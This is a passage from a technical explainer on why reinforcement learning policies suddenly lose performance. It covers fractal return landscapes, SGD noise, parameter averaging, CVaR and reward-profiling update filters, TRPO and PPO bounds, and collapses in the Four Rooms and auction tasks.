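These tests disturbed the robot's state, whereas an update disturbs the policy. A mathematical result connects the two. As Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) explain in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, the return landscape can become fractal, with sharp variation at every scale, if

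λ > −ln γ,

where γ is the discount factor. A deviation grows by e^(λt), while discounting shrinks the weight of later rewards by γ^t. If the deviation grows faster than the discount shrinks, a tiny change now can still have a large effect on the discounted return. With γ at 0.99, −ln γ is about 0.01, so growth of just over 1% per step is enough.

Beyond that point, the theory limits the change in return only to some constant times

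(change in parameters)^(−ln γ / λ).

In the example with a = 1.1, the exponent is 0.01/0.095, or about 0.105. Making the parameter change a thousand times smaller then only halves the limit, whereas in a smooth landscape the limit would also become a thousand times smaller. This is a worst case, and most small updates do far less damage, but it explains why a low learning rate cannot rule out sudden drops.

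### Swings in reward with a steady training loss

Errors in the critic and changes in the data can also make a reinforcement learning agent's return fluctuate. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) studied the feedback loop without these two causes by using imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning. A network learned to copy a trained agent's actions from a fixed set of recordings, without a reward or a critic, and its own behaviour could not change the data. SGD is *stochastic gradient descent*, the usual method of updating a network from small random batches of data.

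The imitator learned from recordings of 1,000 Walker2d episodes by an agent trained with soft actor-critic. The researchers tested the imitator after each of 10,000 consecutive updates. Its reward swung by more than 50% of the maximum, while its copying error on held-out recordings varied by less than 1% of that error's range. In many pairs of checkpoints, the one with the lower error earned less reward.

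Block and colleagues then tried many changes to training. The swings persisted even with fresh recordings at every step, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Changing the network size or using standard regularisation did not remove them either. Much larger batches and a sharply falling learning rate reduced the swings, but made training slower or required more computation. Both changes reduce the random part of each update, which suggests that the feedback loop turns this randomness into large swings in reward.

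Of the remedies that needed little extra computation, the most effective was averaging the parameters over time, as TD3 does for the copies that supply its targets. If each update moves the average 0.1% of the way towards the current parameters, for example, the average covers roughly the last thousand updates. Training continues on the current parameters, but the robot acts with the averaged ones.

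A model with one parameter shows why averaging can help. Suppose the best value is 0, and the walker falls if the parameter is more than 0.15 away from it. If random updates scatter the parameter around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the walker falls at about 13% of checkpoints, even though the training loss, half the squared distance from 0, averages only 0.005. If averaging reduces the standard deviation to 0.03, the limit is five standard deviations away, and the walker falls at fewer than one checkpoint in a million.

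The table shows three of the 24 networks that Block and colleagues tested on Walker2d. A reward of 1 matches that of the agent they copied. Each figure is the median of three seeds over the middle half of training. A *transformer* is the type of network used in language models.

| Imitator | Mean reward, no averaging | Mean reward, averaging | Range of reward, no averaging | Range of reward, averaging |
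|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, 1,024 units wide | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 6-layer transformer, 512 wide | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 4 layers, 128 units wide | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

All 24 networks had a range above 0.10 without averaging, and averaging brought 20 of them down to 0.10 or less. It helped least with some of the narrowest networks, whose reward still swung widely.

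It is less clear how well this applies to reinforcement learning. Block and colleagues suspect that the effect is weaker when an agent collects its own data, because the agent then visits the states its mistakes lead to and can learn to recover from them. Their only evidence was a small, informal experiment in which slightly broader data significantly reduced the swings.

*Echo* (2026) tested a limited form of averaging on an auxiliary policy whose actions help to set the critic's targets. Averaging raised the final mean return by 210 on the hopper and 369 on the ant, and reduced the variation between seeds. On the walker, it lowered the return by 687 and increased the variation. As in TD3, the averaging affected only the critic's targets, so these results don't show what would happen if an agent acted with averaged parameters.

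### Paths between policies of the same run

Averaging can work only if the parameters between good policies also give a good policy. There is no general reason to expect this from a neural network. Rahn and colleagues tested it by mixing the parameters of two policies:

mixed parameters = α × first policy + (1 − α) × second policy.

Researchers gradually changed the parameters of one policy into those of another and measured the return at points in between. The two policies had similar average returns, but small changes to the parameters made the return vary more for one than for the other.

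When both policies came from the same TD3 run, the return stayed close to its original level along the path, even when the policies were more than 100,000 training steps apart. The curve was jagged near the noisy policy and became smoother towards the stable one. When the policies came from different runs, the return was very low along a wide stretch of the path.

The researchers repeated the test with 500 random pairs of each kind per robot and 100 mixed policies per pair. They counted a collapse when the average return around a mixed policy was less than 10% of the lower of the two original policies' returns. Collapses were far rarer between policies from the same run than between policies from different runs, and a smaller test on four Atari games showed the same pattern. Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specialises in one family of behaviours, and that policies within a family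 can be mixed safely.

A fragile policy can therefore have a much more stable counterpart with a similar return and no bad policies between the two. But ordinary training doesn't necessarily reach the stable policy, and an engineer can't mix it in until the run has found it.

### Rejecting updates that make the tail worse

Rahn and colleagues looked for such stable policies by filtering the updates of TD3. Before accepting an update, their procedure estimates how vulnerable the policy would be to the next one:

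1. Make many separate trial updates from the current policy and record the returns.
2. Compute the proposed new policy, and make many separate trial updates from that one too.
3. Compare the average of the worst 10% of returns in each set.
4. Accept the proposed policy if its average is at least (1 − δ) times that of the current one, where δ is a small tolerance. Otherwise restore the previous networks and replay buffer.

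The average of the worst outcomes is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. In the earlier example with 20 returns, the worst 10% are 400 and 1,200, so the CVaR is 800. With a tolerance of 5%, the proposed policy would need a CVaR of at least 760.

The left-tail probability would be a bad test here because a uniformly poor policy can pass it. For example, a robot that earns 100 after every update has a left-tail probability of zero, but its CVaR is only 100, so the procedure would reject its policy.

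Over 40 updates, the filter reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 did. The experiment covered at least ten starting policies per robot, with five runs from each. This is good evidence that the filter can stabilise an existing policy. But a full TD3 run makes hundreds of thousands of updates, and the experiment does not show that the filter would keep a whole run stable.

The amount of simulation required would be a serious obstacle. If each set contains 1,000 trial updates, as in the survey of 600 policies, one decision requires 2,000 test episodes of up to 1,000 steps. That is up to two million simulated steps, twice as many as TD3 used for its entire training run. Forty decisions would need up to 80 million steps, though reusing the current policy's results after a rejection would save some of this. On a real robot, testing the bad successors would also cause many of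 the falls the procedure is meant to prevent.

*Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling* (Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter that needs less computation and compares the returns of the current and proposed policies. The simplest version keeps whichever policy scores higher in a few extra episodes. Another version also tests a mixture of their parameters and keeps the best of the three. The filter acts before a bad update takes effect, rather than restoring a saved policy after performance drops.

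A few episodes can give the wrong answer when returns are noisy. To estimate every return within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over T updates, Ahmed and colleagues require

number of episodes ≥ B² / (2ε²) × ln(2T/δ),

where B is the highest possible return and the lowest is zero. Here δ is the accepted chance of an error. With B = 1,000, ε = 50, T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this means about 2,120 episodes for each policy at every update. Even then, an accepted policy could be up to 100 points worse than the old one. In practice the method uses far fewer episodes and so loses the guarantee. On eight control tasks, Ahmed and colleagues report learning up to 1.5 times as fast, and up to 1.75 times less variance in return on some of them.

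This filter checks only the return of the new policy, not the returns of nearby policies, so it would accept a fast but precarious gait that scores 3,000. If the next update made the robot fall, the filter would reject it. The agent would keep its good score but might reject many updates in a row. The CVaR filter needs more computation because it is meant to avoid the precarious gait altogether.

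### Penalising skewness and kurtosis

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tried to get a similar benefit without the trial updates. They gave PPO a critic that predicts a whole distribution of returns, represented by 51 values, instead of a single average. They then computed either the *skewness* of this distribution, which measures how lopsided it is, or its *kurtosis*, which measures how heavy its tails are. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of the chosen measure from the advantage:

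new advantage = old advantage − weight × kurtosis.

The method tries to steer the policy away from situations with extreme outcomes. The predicted distribution describes chance events while the agent acts, and the post-update distribution describes chance in learning, so the method works only if reducing the first kind of variation also reduces the second.

Jabs and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds for 60 million steps. The table shows the average standard deviation of the post-update returns, so lower numbers mean a quieter neighbourhood:

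| Robot | PPO | PPO with CVaR filter | Distributional critic, no penalty | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

On Walker2D, the kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by about 75%, from 799 to 196, with similar returns. The new critic alone raised the spread to 1,246, so the improvement came from the penalty. On HalfCheetah, the same penalty raised the spread from 265 to 413, and every alternative did worse than plain PPO.

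Jabs and colleagues think the kurtosis penalty helps when the critic's estimates correlate poorly with the returns that policies earn after an update. The correlation was 0.74 on HalfCheetah, where PPO was already the most stable, and 0.20 on Walker2D. These two extremes fit the explanation, but the ant and the hopper fit it less well. Their correlations were almost equal, at 0.49 and 0.50, yet the penalty reduced the spread by 27% on the ant and 75% on the hopper. With only four tasks, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

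It is also unclear how the penalty works. In the published formula, it depends on the state and not on the action, so it lowers the advantage of every action in that state equally and does not by itself favor safer ones. The skewness formula also keeps the sign, so it raises the advantage in states with a long tail of bad outcomes and lowers it in states with a long tail of good ones. Jabs and colleagues leave a formal theory to future work, and for now the large improvements on two robots are better supported than the explanation for them.

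### Noise that smooths the landscape

Exploration noise makes individual actions less reliable, but it can also make a jagged return landscape easier to optimize. When a policy adds random noise to its actions, its expected return is an average over nearby actions, which changes more smoothly than the return of any single action. Wang, Herbert and Gao show that Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise smooths the landscape according to the same equation that describes how heat spreads, so sharp peaks and dips disappear first.

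A test of this used a hopper that had to learn to stand, with five seeds for each level of noise. Training was stable when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.5. At 0.005, the landscape stayed too jagged, and at 5, the noise hid the useful differences between actions. After training at 0.05, the landscape around the final policy was smooth even without the noise, because the hopper had learned a stable way to stand.

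Smoothing can also remove the best policy. Suppose a precise command earns a reward of 1,000 if it is within 0.01 of the right value and nothing otherwise, while a cruder command earns 300 over a wide range. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, a policy centred on the precise command is accurate enough only 16% of the time and earns about 160 on average. The algorithm will therefore select the cruder command.

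Something similar happened with a simulated quadrotor that had to balance with two rotors. It tips over unless both rotors push equally hard, so the best policy sits on a narrow spike in the landscape. When Wang, Herbert and Gao started training from that policy, the return fell after one round and never recovered. The quadrotor's dynamics are not chaotic, so a good policy can be fragile without the exponential growth seen in the walkers.

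An algorithm can also add noise to the parameters themselves. *Evolution strategies* make many slightly altered copies of a network, test each one, and move the network towards the copies that scored well. This maximises the average return of the altered copies, so a policy scores badly if small changes to its parameters sharply reduce its return. *Genetic algorithms* also test altered copies, but keep the best ones instead of moving a single network towards them.

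In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) compared how much random change a network can tolerate after training with evolution strategies, genetic algorithms or PPO on tasks that change during training. They made larger and larger random changes to a trained network until half of the altered copies could no longer solve the task. The size of the changes at that point, relative to the network's weights, is the *neighbourhood width*. Across 13 settings with simple control and navigation tasks, the median width was 3.9 times PPO's for evolution strategies and 2.3 times for genetic algorithms. A PPO variant that reduces churn had neighbourhoods 1.4 times as wide as standard PPO's.

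Random changes might be an unfair test for PPO because its updates follow a particular direction, so Nisioti and colleagues repeated the measurement along the path PPO took on the next task. PPO's neighbourhood was typically just as narrow along that path.

Neighbourhood width and left-tail probability measure different things. A policy that fails after 10% of small changes can still have a wide neighbourhood, because the width depends on when half of the copies fail. The advantage of evolution strategies was also much smaller on HalfCheetah, the only one of these four Brax robots in the comparison. Nisioti and colleagues measured the change in actions instead of the loss in returns, and evolution strategies had neighbourhoods only 1.05 to 1.8 times as wide as PPO's. PPO also had higher returns on HalfCheetah, even without task changes. Good policies for this robot seem to need finely tuned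 parameters, which PPO can find but evolution strategies miss because they smooth out narrow peaks in the returns.

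## A grid of rooms and an auction: tracing how a good policy is lost

A sudden fall in a simulated walker's return is easier to measure than to explain, but two problems published in May 2026 are small enough to follow step by step. In one, an agent crosses a grid of four rooms, and researchers can compare its critic's estimate for each square with the correct value. In the other, an agent bids in an auction where every bid below 5 loses.

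### A lower bound on the next policy's return

An update that looks like an improvement can make a policy worse. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large a change is safe. They started from an exact relation between two policies:

new return = old return + discounted sum of advantages along the new policy's path,

where each advantage compares an action with the old policy's average choice in that state. The algorithm can't calculate this sum, because all its data comes from the old policy's path. It therefore uses a *surrogate*, which adds up the advantages over the states that the old policy visited. The surrogate is accurate for very small changes and becomes less reliable as the new policy reaches different states.

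Their method, *conservative policy iteration*, mixes a small share α of a proposed policy into the old one:

new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × proposed policy.

The surrogate correctly accounts for the first time the agent departs from the old policy, and can be wrong only if the agent departs again. The chance of two departures grows with α², so halving α halves the expected gain but cuts the possible error to a quarter. If the proposed policy has a positive average advantage, some small α is therefore guaranteed to improve the return.

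The safe share, α, is tiny, though. Kakade and Langford recommend α = (1 − γ)A/(4R), where R is the largest possible reward and A is the proposed policy's average advantage, with policy values scaled to lie between 0 and R. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and A = 0.1, α is 0.00025, so the agent would follow the proposed policy in one decision out of 4,000.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended this result from mixtures to any pair of policies that choose actions at random:

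new return ≥ surrogate estimate − 4εγ/(1 − γ)² × largest KL divergence.

The surrogate estimate includes the old return, and ε is the largest absolute advantage. The *KL divergence* measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero if they are identical. The formula uses its largest value over all states. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side can never lower the return, because that side already equals the old return when the policy is unchanged.

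With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the divergence is multiplied by 4 × 0.99 / 0.0001 = 39,600. Suppose that in every state the agent chooses between two equally likely actions, one with an advantage of 1 and the other of −1. Raising the better action's probability from 0.5 to 0.5 + d increases the surrogate by 200d, but the penalty is about 79,200d², which exceeds the gain once d is above about 0.0025. Even when every state offers the largest possible advantage, the theorem guarantees an improvement only up to a probability of about 50.25% for the better action. Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, calculate a similar limit of a quarter of a percent for conservative policy iteration.

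### What TRPO and PPO leave out

Schulman and colleagues recognised that such steps would be too small to be useful. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate within a trust region, a fixed limit on the KL divergence. They set the limit to 0.01 for their simulated robots. With the constant above, the penalty for a divergence of 0.01 is 396. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted return cannot exceed 100, so the theorem does not rule out an update that loses all of it.

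TRPO also limits the average divergence over visited states instead of the largest one, so the policy can still change a lot in states it rarely visits. If a policy changes only in states that make up 1% of visits, an average of 0.01 allows a divergence of 1 there, which is enough to cut an action's probability from 50% to 3.5%. On a cart-pole task, the only one where the researchers could enforce the limit in every state, limiting the average worked about as well as limiting the largest divergence. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) later used the average divergence to prove a bound on how much return a single round of TRPO can lose.

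The theory also assumes that the algorithm knows the advantages exactly, but a real agent has to estimate them. Despite these gaps, TRPO learned to make a simulated hopper and walker move forward, while a similar method with a fixed penalty instead of a fixed limit did not.

PPO replaces the limit on divergence with clipping. For each action in the batch, let r be its new probability divided by its old one, and A its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

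min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A),

where the clip function moves any r outside the range to the nearest end of it, and c is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Suppose A is 2 and c is 0.2. Raising r from 1 to 1.2 increases the term from 2 to 2.4, but raising it further gains nothing, so the gradient is zero. If A is −2, lowering r below 0.8 gains nothing. But if other updates have pushed r the wrong way, to 1.5, the minimum is the unclipped value of −3, and the gradient still pushes r back down.

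In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three seeds each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Training without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39, because on the HalfCheetah task the agent ended up far worse than an untrained one. Penalties on the KL divergence averaged between 0.62 and 0.74.

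Clipping is useful, but r can still leave the range, even for actions in the batch. Sandhu and Parr cite 2020 measurements in which both TRPO and PPO had an average divergence of around 0.05, at least 20 times too large to guarantee improvement. The theory is still influential, and *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same bound to design algorithms for language models.

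### PPO's collapse in Four Rooms

Sandhu and Parr ran PPO on Four Rooms, a standard grid world. The agent starts in the top-left room and has to reach a goal in the bottom-right one. Its moves are noisy, so it sometimes goes in a direction it didn't choose. Under the best policy, the agent usually goes through the top-right room, but continues through the bottom-left room if noise has pushed it that way.

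PPO improved at first. Around iteration 50, its critic began to overestimate the value of squares along the left wall. By iteration 60, the policy had learned to avoid the bottom-left room, so the agent collected little data there. The return fell suddenly around iteration 80. By iteration 90, the policy's true value in that room (the return an agent would actually get from there) had dropped sharply. Around iteration 100, the critic overestimated the bottom-left corner, and the agent explored it too much before learning to stay out of the room altogether.

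The return then recovered, but the agent had not relearned what it had lost, even though the learning curve alone would suggest it had. Its final policy always tries to take the top route, even when noise has pushed the agent closer to the bottom one.

According to Sandhu and Parr, the critic was wrong in states that the old policy rarely visited and the new policy would visit more often. They prove a bound that includes this error. If A is the new policy's average advantage as estimated by the critic, and E is the critic's average error, then

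(A − E)/(1 − γ) ≤ change in return ≤ (A + E)/(1 − γ).

Both averages are over the states and actions of the *new* policy. Suppose the critic's error is 0.01 in familiar rooms and 0.5 in the bottom-left room. Under an old policy that spends 1% of its time in that room, the average error is about 0.015. If the new policy spends 20% of its time there, the average error is 0.108. Suppose also that the estimated advantage is 0.05 and γ is 0.99. The update would appear to raise the return by at least 3.5 if we used the old policy's average error, but with the new policy's average error, it could lower the return by as much as 5.8.

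This is hard to fix by training the critic longer on the same data, because the critic may already be accurate for the states the old policy visited. Policy oscillation has a similar cause. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) describes such errors as a general risk of replacing a table of values with an approximation.

Unlike the Pong agent, which kept running into the penalty, PPO learned to avoid the room it needed to practise in, so it stopped collecting the data that could have corrected its mistake.

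### Evaluating one policy for longer

A conservative update keeps the new policy close to the states where the critic has data. Sandhu and Parr instead collect data from the states that the next policy is likely to visit. Their algorithm, SV-PPO (for *stable value*), keeps two policies. The *target policy* stays fixed while the critic learns its value. The *behavioural policy* collects the data and changes slightly each round, with PPO's usual clipping. Once the critic's estimates have settled, the behavioural policy becomes the new target.

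The behavioural policy therefore explores the states before the change. It changes in small steps, but the target policy can change a lot at once. Since the data comes from the behavioural policy and the critic evaluates the target policy, the algorithm reweights each step in the data by how likely the target policy was to take the same action.

In Four Rooms, SV-PPO kept its first target policy until round 30 and replaced its target 40 times in 195 rounds. The critic still overestimated the bottom-left corner at times, but less widely. The agent soon corrected the error by exploring the room, and it reached the best policy. This result supports the explanation for PPO's collapse, but SV-PPO changes both the data and the critic's task, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

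The researchers also tested two versions of SV-PPO on 16 Atari games with five seeds. One waits for the estimates to settle before replacing its target, and the other replaces it every nine rounds. The first had a higher mean final score than PPO on 11 games. The difference was statistically significant at the lenient 10% level on six of them, and SV-PPO was never significantly worse. The version with the fixed schedule was significantly better on seven games. It scored nearly eight times as much as PPO on Asterix, but its median score across games was only 4% higher, and on Bowling it averaged 30% lower.

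Results on 12 simulated control tasks were weaker. The adaptive version performed about as well as PPO, but it replaced its target in about 97% of rounds, so the two algorithms were nearly the same. A fixed schedule of eight rounds was a stronger test of the idea. It reached a median of 97% of PPO's score across all tasks, but scored 27% below PPO on the walker and 22% below on a task where an arm pushes an object.

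Sandhu and Parr suspect that the reweighting causes these losses. When policies are nearly deterministic, a small difference between them can make an action likely under one and very unlikely under the other, so the weights vary widely. The method needs no extra data and only one additional pass through the policy network, but its guarantee assumes that the critic's error is small, and the algorithm can't measure this error. The algorithm relies on the estimates having stopped changing, which can also happen when they are wrong.

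### Bidding next to a cliff

*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) uses an auction to show a different way for useful data to disappear. An agent takes part in five auctions per episode against a competitor who always bids 5. The higher bid wins, and the winner pays what it bid. Each win is worth 10 to the agent, paid at the end of the episode. A bid of 8 therefore makes a profit of 2, a bid of 6 makes 4, and a bid just above 5 makes almost 5, but a bid of 4.9 loses and earns nothing. The maximum profit is about 25 per episode.

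The best bid is just above the bids that lose. As long as the agent wins, lower bids earn higher returns in its data. If an update lowers its bids too far, it loses every auction and every return is zero. Kumar and colleagues tested REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that changes the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed. When every return is zero, the update is also zero, so the policy doesn't change.

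This can happen even when winning is still possible. The agent draws its bids from a bell-shaped distribution, and each round of training uses 250 bids. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean of 4, about six bids per round still win. If the mean is 3, a winning bid is four standard deviations above it, and the agent would win about once in 126 rounds.

Kumar and colleagues started each policy with a mean bid of 10, so that it would win at first. They also tested an actor-critic method. The table shows what happened over 500 rounds, with three seeds per setting:

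| Algorithm | Learning rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁷ | All three collapsed early |
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁶ | Two collapsed early, one stayed at a low reward |
| REINFORCE | 10⁻⁵ | None ever reached an average reward of 1 |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁹ | All three improved slowly without collapsing |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁸ | All three improved, then collapsed late |
| Actor-critic | 10⁻⁷ | All three collapsed early |

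A collapse here means the average reward reached at least 5 and then ended below 1. Updates can be large even at these small learning rates, because the algorithms add up the loss over the whole batch and don't rescale the rewards. The slow actor-critic runs might also have collapsed with more training, since they had not yet come close to the best bids.

Subtracting a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected return, from each return did not change REINFORCE's outcomes in the table. With a baseline, a lost auction can still produce an update, because its return of zero is lower than expected. But once the agent always loses, the baseline also approaches zero, and the data no longer indicate which way to change the policy.

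Two changes helped REINFORCE much more. One rescales each update so that the parameters always move about the same distance. With this change, all 18 REINFORCE runs kept a high reward for 1,000 rounds, with or without a baseline. The other replaces the network's output function, which has a sharp corner, with a smooth one. With the smooth function, all the REINFORCE runs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ succeeded. A run had to average only 5 out of 25 over the last 100 rounds for its reward to count as high.

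### A critic that preferred losing bids

The actor-critic method still collapsed late in two of nine runs with rescaled updates. When Kumar and colleagues combined rescaling with the smooth output function, it did so in five of nine, though they also used larger update sizes.

To find out why, they repeated one of the runs that had collapsed and examined its critic after 225 updates. They compared the critic's estimates with simulated returns in a state where the agent had already won one auction and had two left. In simulation, a bid just below 5 returned about 10, the payment due for the earlier win. Bidding just above 5 raised the return to about 15, because it added a second payment of 10 and cost 5.

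The critic valued the losing bid at about 0 and the winning bid at about −5. It predicted almost no reward for the rest of the episode, so its estimates included the cost of winning but left out the payment at the end. An actor that follows these estimates learns to bid below 5. Smaller updates would only delay this.

It is less clear whether the critic's error started the collapse. The simulated return after a loss was 10.013, of which 10 came from the earlier win, so the policy's expected return from the last auction in this state was almost zero. The policy may already have been bidding too low. Training on losing episodes would also lead a critic to predict zero, so the error could be both a cause and a result of the decline, and one state from one run isn't enough to show which came first.

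Rescaling limits how far the parameters move, but a small change in parameters can still change the bids a lot. Limiting the change in the policy itself, as TRPO and PPO are designed to do, might therefore work better, although it would not correct the critic either. The researchers did not test TRPO or PPO.

### How commitment weakens the gradient

An agent can also lose its learning signal without a cliff in the reward. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, and takes the better one with probability

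p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)),

where θ is a parameter. This is the two-action case of *softmax*, the usual way to turn a network's outputs into probabilities. The expected reward changes with θ at a rate of

p(1 − p) × reward difference.

At p = 0.5, this is 0.25 times the reward difference. At p = 0.001, it is about 0.001 times the difference, or 250 times smaller. The gradient still points towards the better action, but the policy hardly moves. With a reward difference of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 takes about 130 exact gradient updates. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 10,000. A real agent also has to estimate the gradient from samples, and at p = 0.001 it tries the better action only once in 1,000 decisions on average.

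When a problem has several states, the gradient also depends on how often the agent visits each one. Kakade and Langford give an example with two states, i and j, in which the agent initially spends 20% of its time in j. As it learns to stay in i, it visits j less often and so learns more slowly in j. Its time in j falls to about one part in ten million, and the average reward stays flat for a very long time. This happens even with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, so a low learning rate does not always prevent it.

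Policies with bell-shaped distributions can have the opposite problem. Zhang, Li and Li (2020), in *Policy Search by Target Distribution Learning for Continuous Control*, point out that for these policies the gradient with respect to the mean contains the factor

(action − mean) / (standard deviation)².

A typical action is about one standard deviation from the mean, so the factor is about 1 divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation shrinks from 0.5 to 0.005, the gradient becomes 100 times larger. A policy that is almost right can then jump far away in one update.

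Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with a one-step task in which the penalty is the square of the action, so the best action is always 0. Over 100 runs, PPO typically oscillated and diverged. A smaller clipping range delayed the instability but did not prevent it. Setting a minimum variance reduced the penalty, but training was still unstable. An entropy bonus stabilised training but worsened the final result. As a policy becomes more certain, its gradient can therefore vanish or explode, depending on how the policy represents its actions.

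### Step sizes and overcommitment

Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, studied how the step size, or learning rate, leads to early commitment. Their agent moves around a square with two goals. The nearer goal gives a reward of 1, the farther one gives 10, and each move gives −0.01. They trained REINFORCE with 800 random step sizes between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁴, for up to 100,000 episodes per run.

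Step sizes below the best one usually led to a good policy, but more slowly. With step sizes just above it, many runs took far longer or failed. The best step size was close to the point where failures began, and sometimes slightly past it. This makes tuning risky, because a value that works well on one task can be too large for a similar one.

The researchers considered two explanations for the failures. A large step could make the policy worse, or it could make the policy nearly deterministic before the agent had found the better goal. They therefore tracked the policy's entropy, which for two actions is 0.69 when both are equally likely and 0.008 when one has a probability of 0.999.

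Larger steps reduced entropy faster. Sudden drops in return happened in both successful and failed runs, so a drop alone did not ruin a run. The failed runs were stuck at a constant return with low entropy. Jordan and colleagues conclude that an agent can recover from a bad step if it still explores enough. They call early commitment to a poor choice *overcommitment*.

PPO showed the same cliff on the two-goal task and the simulated ant. With neural networks, though, a larger step size sometimes raised its final entropy. On the two-goal task, entropy fell, rose again and then dropped suddenly at the cliff as the step size grew. On the ant, the spread of the actions shrank just above the best step size but grew at very large ones, where training was probably diverging.

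Some neural network policies failed even with small steps, particularly those with bell-shaped distributions, so overcommitment doesn't explain every failure. Jordan and colleagues suspect that these policies can't represent going to either of two goals because a bell-shaped distribution has only one peak. They also suspect that the network's internal features deteriorate, which can make PPO's clipping fail too.

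Their results also show a limit of the theory of safe improvement. For an agent that wanders around and rarely reaches either goal, always going to the nearer goal is an improvement, so an algorithm that guarantees a higher return at every update could lead the agent to that policy. The agent would then have almost no chance of discovering the reward of 10, even though no update had lowered its return.

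### Does the update rule cause the commitment?

Turner and Einhorn, in the forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, argue that the usual definition of advantage pushes policies towards a single action. In their example, a language model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The advantage is the reward minus the critic's current estimate for the state, and the critic always replaces that estimate with the latest reward.

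The critic's estimate starts at 0, and both words are equally likely. The first "wedding" has an advantage of 1, which raises its probability to 73%. The estimate is now 1, so the next "party" has an advantage of −0.5, which raises the probability of "wedding" to 82%. The estimate then drops to 0.5, and the next "wedding" is again better than expected. The same reward can keep strengthening the same word forever. A third completion might earn 2, but the model may never generate it.

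Their alternative, *action-conditioned TD error*, subtracts an estimate for the chosen word instead of one for the state. Once the model correctly predicts that "wedding" earns 1, choosing it again no longer changes the probabilities. In the example, they settle at about 62% for "wedding" and 38% for "party".

Several replies to the post disputed the diagnosis. One commenter blamed the critic's learning rate, arguing that an estimate that averaged many rewards would not keep jumping between 1 and 0.5. Another blamed too little exploration, and added that once an agent knows which action is best, it should stop choosing worse ones, even occasionally. Turner answered that a gradually decreasing learning rate would probably stop the unlimited reinforcement, but that his method works with a constant one.

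The two-action formula supports the commenters on this point. It has no critic and no fluctuating estimate, yet the gradient always pushes p, the probability of the better action, towards 1. Ordinary policy gradients are designed to maximise expected reward, and when one action is best, that means always choosing it. This is harmful if the agent commits before it has tried the better options, as in the two-goal task.

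Turner and Einhorn also tested their method on a small transformer that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO quickly learned the best strategy, which was to alternate between cooperating and defecting. Their method kept a mixture of moves, but the results differed between trials, and the policy may have been drifting towards choosing at random. Settling on one strategy was correct in this test, and the agent earned less reward by keeping a mixture. Turner originally suspected that reinforcement learning was making language models repetitive, but later evidence led him to consider it a smaller cause.

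## PPO on Atari and simulated robots: a collapse without recovery

Kumar and colleagues' auction agents stopped learning because a policy that always loses gets no reward to learn from. PPO can also stop learning because its policy network deteriorates, even when better play would still earn rewards. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) followed this deterioration in six Atari games and four simulated robots: an ant, a half-cheetah, a humanoid and a hopper.

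The experiments used standard networks and settings, and mainly varied how many passes PPO makes over each batch of data before collecting the next. The Atari agents made 4, 6 or 8 passes and the robots 10, 15 or 20, with five seeds per setting. On Atari, each pass consists of four updates, so the agents made 16, 24 or 32 updates per batch.

Performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robot tasks. More passes made the collapse happen sooner, but PPO also collapsed with the usual four passes in the games Phoenix and NameThisGame when the researchers trained it for long enough. They reproduced the collapse with a second, widely used implementation of PPO to rule out a bug in their own code.

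### Features, dead neurons and capacity

A policy network's *features* for a state are the outputs of the last layer before the output layer. This layer has 512 neurons in the Atari networks and 64 in the robots' networks. The output layer computes the action probabilities from the features alone, so two states with the same features get the same probabilities.

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the *pre-activation*, and applies a fixed function to it. The Atari networks use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is *dead* if its output is zero for every state in the batch. No gradient passes through a dead neuron, so the updates can't change the weights that lead into it.

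*Feature rank* measures how varied the features are. Moalla and colleagues measured it as the number of dimensions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the features across a batch. If one neuron always outputs twice as much as another, the two add only one dimension. When the rank is 1, the features of all states are nearly multiples of a single pattern.

*Capacity loss* measures whether a network can still learn something new. The researchers trained a copy of each checkpoint for a fixed time to reproduce the outputs of a freshly initialised network, and recorded the remaining error. If this error grows from one checkpoint to the next, the network is losing plasticity. Catastrophic forgetting is a different problem, because a network may still be able to relearn what it has forgotten, as the Pong agent did.

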